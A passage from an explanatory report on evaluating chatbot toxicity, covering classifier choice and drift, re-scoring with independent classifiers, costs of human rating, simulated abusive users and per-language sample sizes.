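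The replacements have weaknesses too. Detoxify can be downloaded and kept unchanged, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its "latest" label may change. Guard models that take a written policy let each developer define toxicity, so two developers' results are comparable only if both publish their policy and the model version.

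### Better tests and what they cost

The cheapest improvement is to grade with a classifier that was not used in training. Lee and colleagues paid 14 cents to re-score 4,324 texts with a new version of Jev. *Dr. Post-Training* re-scored its models' output with four classifiers, including the one that had supplied the reward, and the result of its main comparison of training methods held under all four. This check was especially useful because the grading classifier it had adopted from earlier work was designed to detect hate speech in Danish, and the text was in English.

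It is harder to find a second classifier that makes different mistakes. Jev confidently missed 30 harmful replies in one test set, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15 of the same 30. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 3. *Dr. Post-Training* used four classifiers, two of which were trained on the same Jigsaw comments. The second classifier also has to measure the right thing. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* used two separate safety classifiers, but their categories include privacy violations and sexual content, so a better overall score doesn't necessarily mean fewer insults.

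Human ratings can reveal errors that several classifiers share, but they take far more work. If raters find no insults in n randomly chosen replies, the true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that insults make up less than 0.1% of replies, raters would have to read 3,000 replies and find none. With three raters per reply and 20 seconds per rating, that is 50 hours of work for one version of one model.

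Welbl and colleagues saved effort by sampling high-scoring texts more heavily and correcting for this in the averages. Such a sample still needs plenty of low-scoring replies, because they include the insults the classifier missed. The work is also hard on the raters, who have to read abuse for hours. DeepMind gave them about an hour of training, which covered wellbeing. It also let them switch to other work or withdraw, and some withdrew.

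Developers can easily keep using the same version of a classifier if they can download it. They should record the version, threshold and date, and keep the model's replies so that others can score them again. If the classifier is only available as an online service, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend re-scoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model joins a benchmark. If those scores have changed, every earlier model needs re-scoring too. A fixed classifier becomes outdated as new slurs appear, so developers may need an old version for comparison and a current one for detection. Storing real conversations also creates a privacy risk that storing scripted ones avoids.

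Tests should include users who become abusive over several turns. Guey and colleagues' design produces 240 replies per model, so three judges labelling them all make 720 judgments before any human checking. Simulated users that react to the model also need testing. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users objected more often after an assistant had challenged their view than after it had endorsed it (20.5% against 8.2%). One GPT-based simulator objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. Three other simulators came close to the real pattern, so developers can avoid this fault, but they have to check for it. The study covers disagreement, and simulated anger could differ from real anger in other ways.

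Finally, developers should report results separately for each dialect and language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective gave an English insult a toxicity score of 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi 0.10. A chatbot equally abusive in both languages would have looked almost harmless in Hindi.

The main difficulty is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model is toxic in 2% of replies in one dialect and 1% in another, a developer needs about 2,300 correctly labelled replies in each. Eight languages would take more than 18,000 replies, labelled by raters who know each language well. The report should also cover fluency and relevance for each group.
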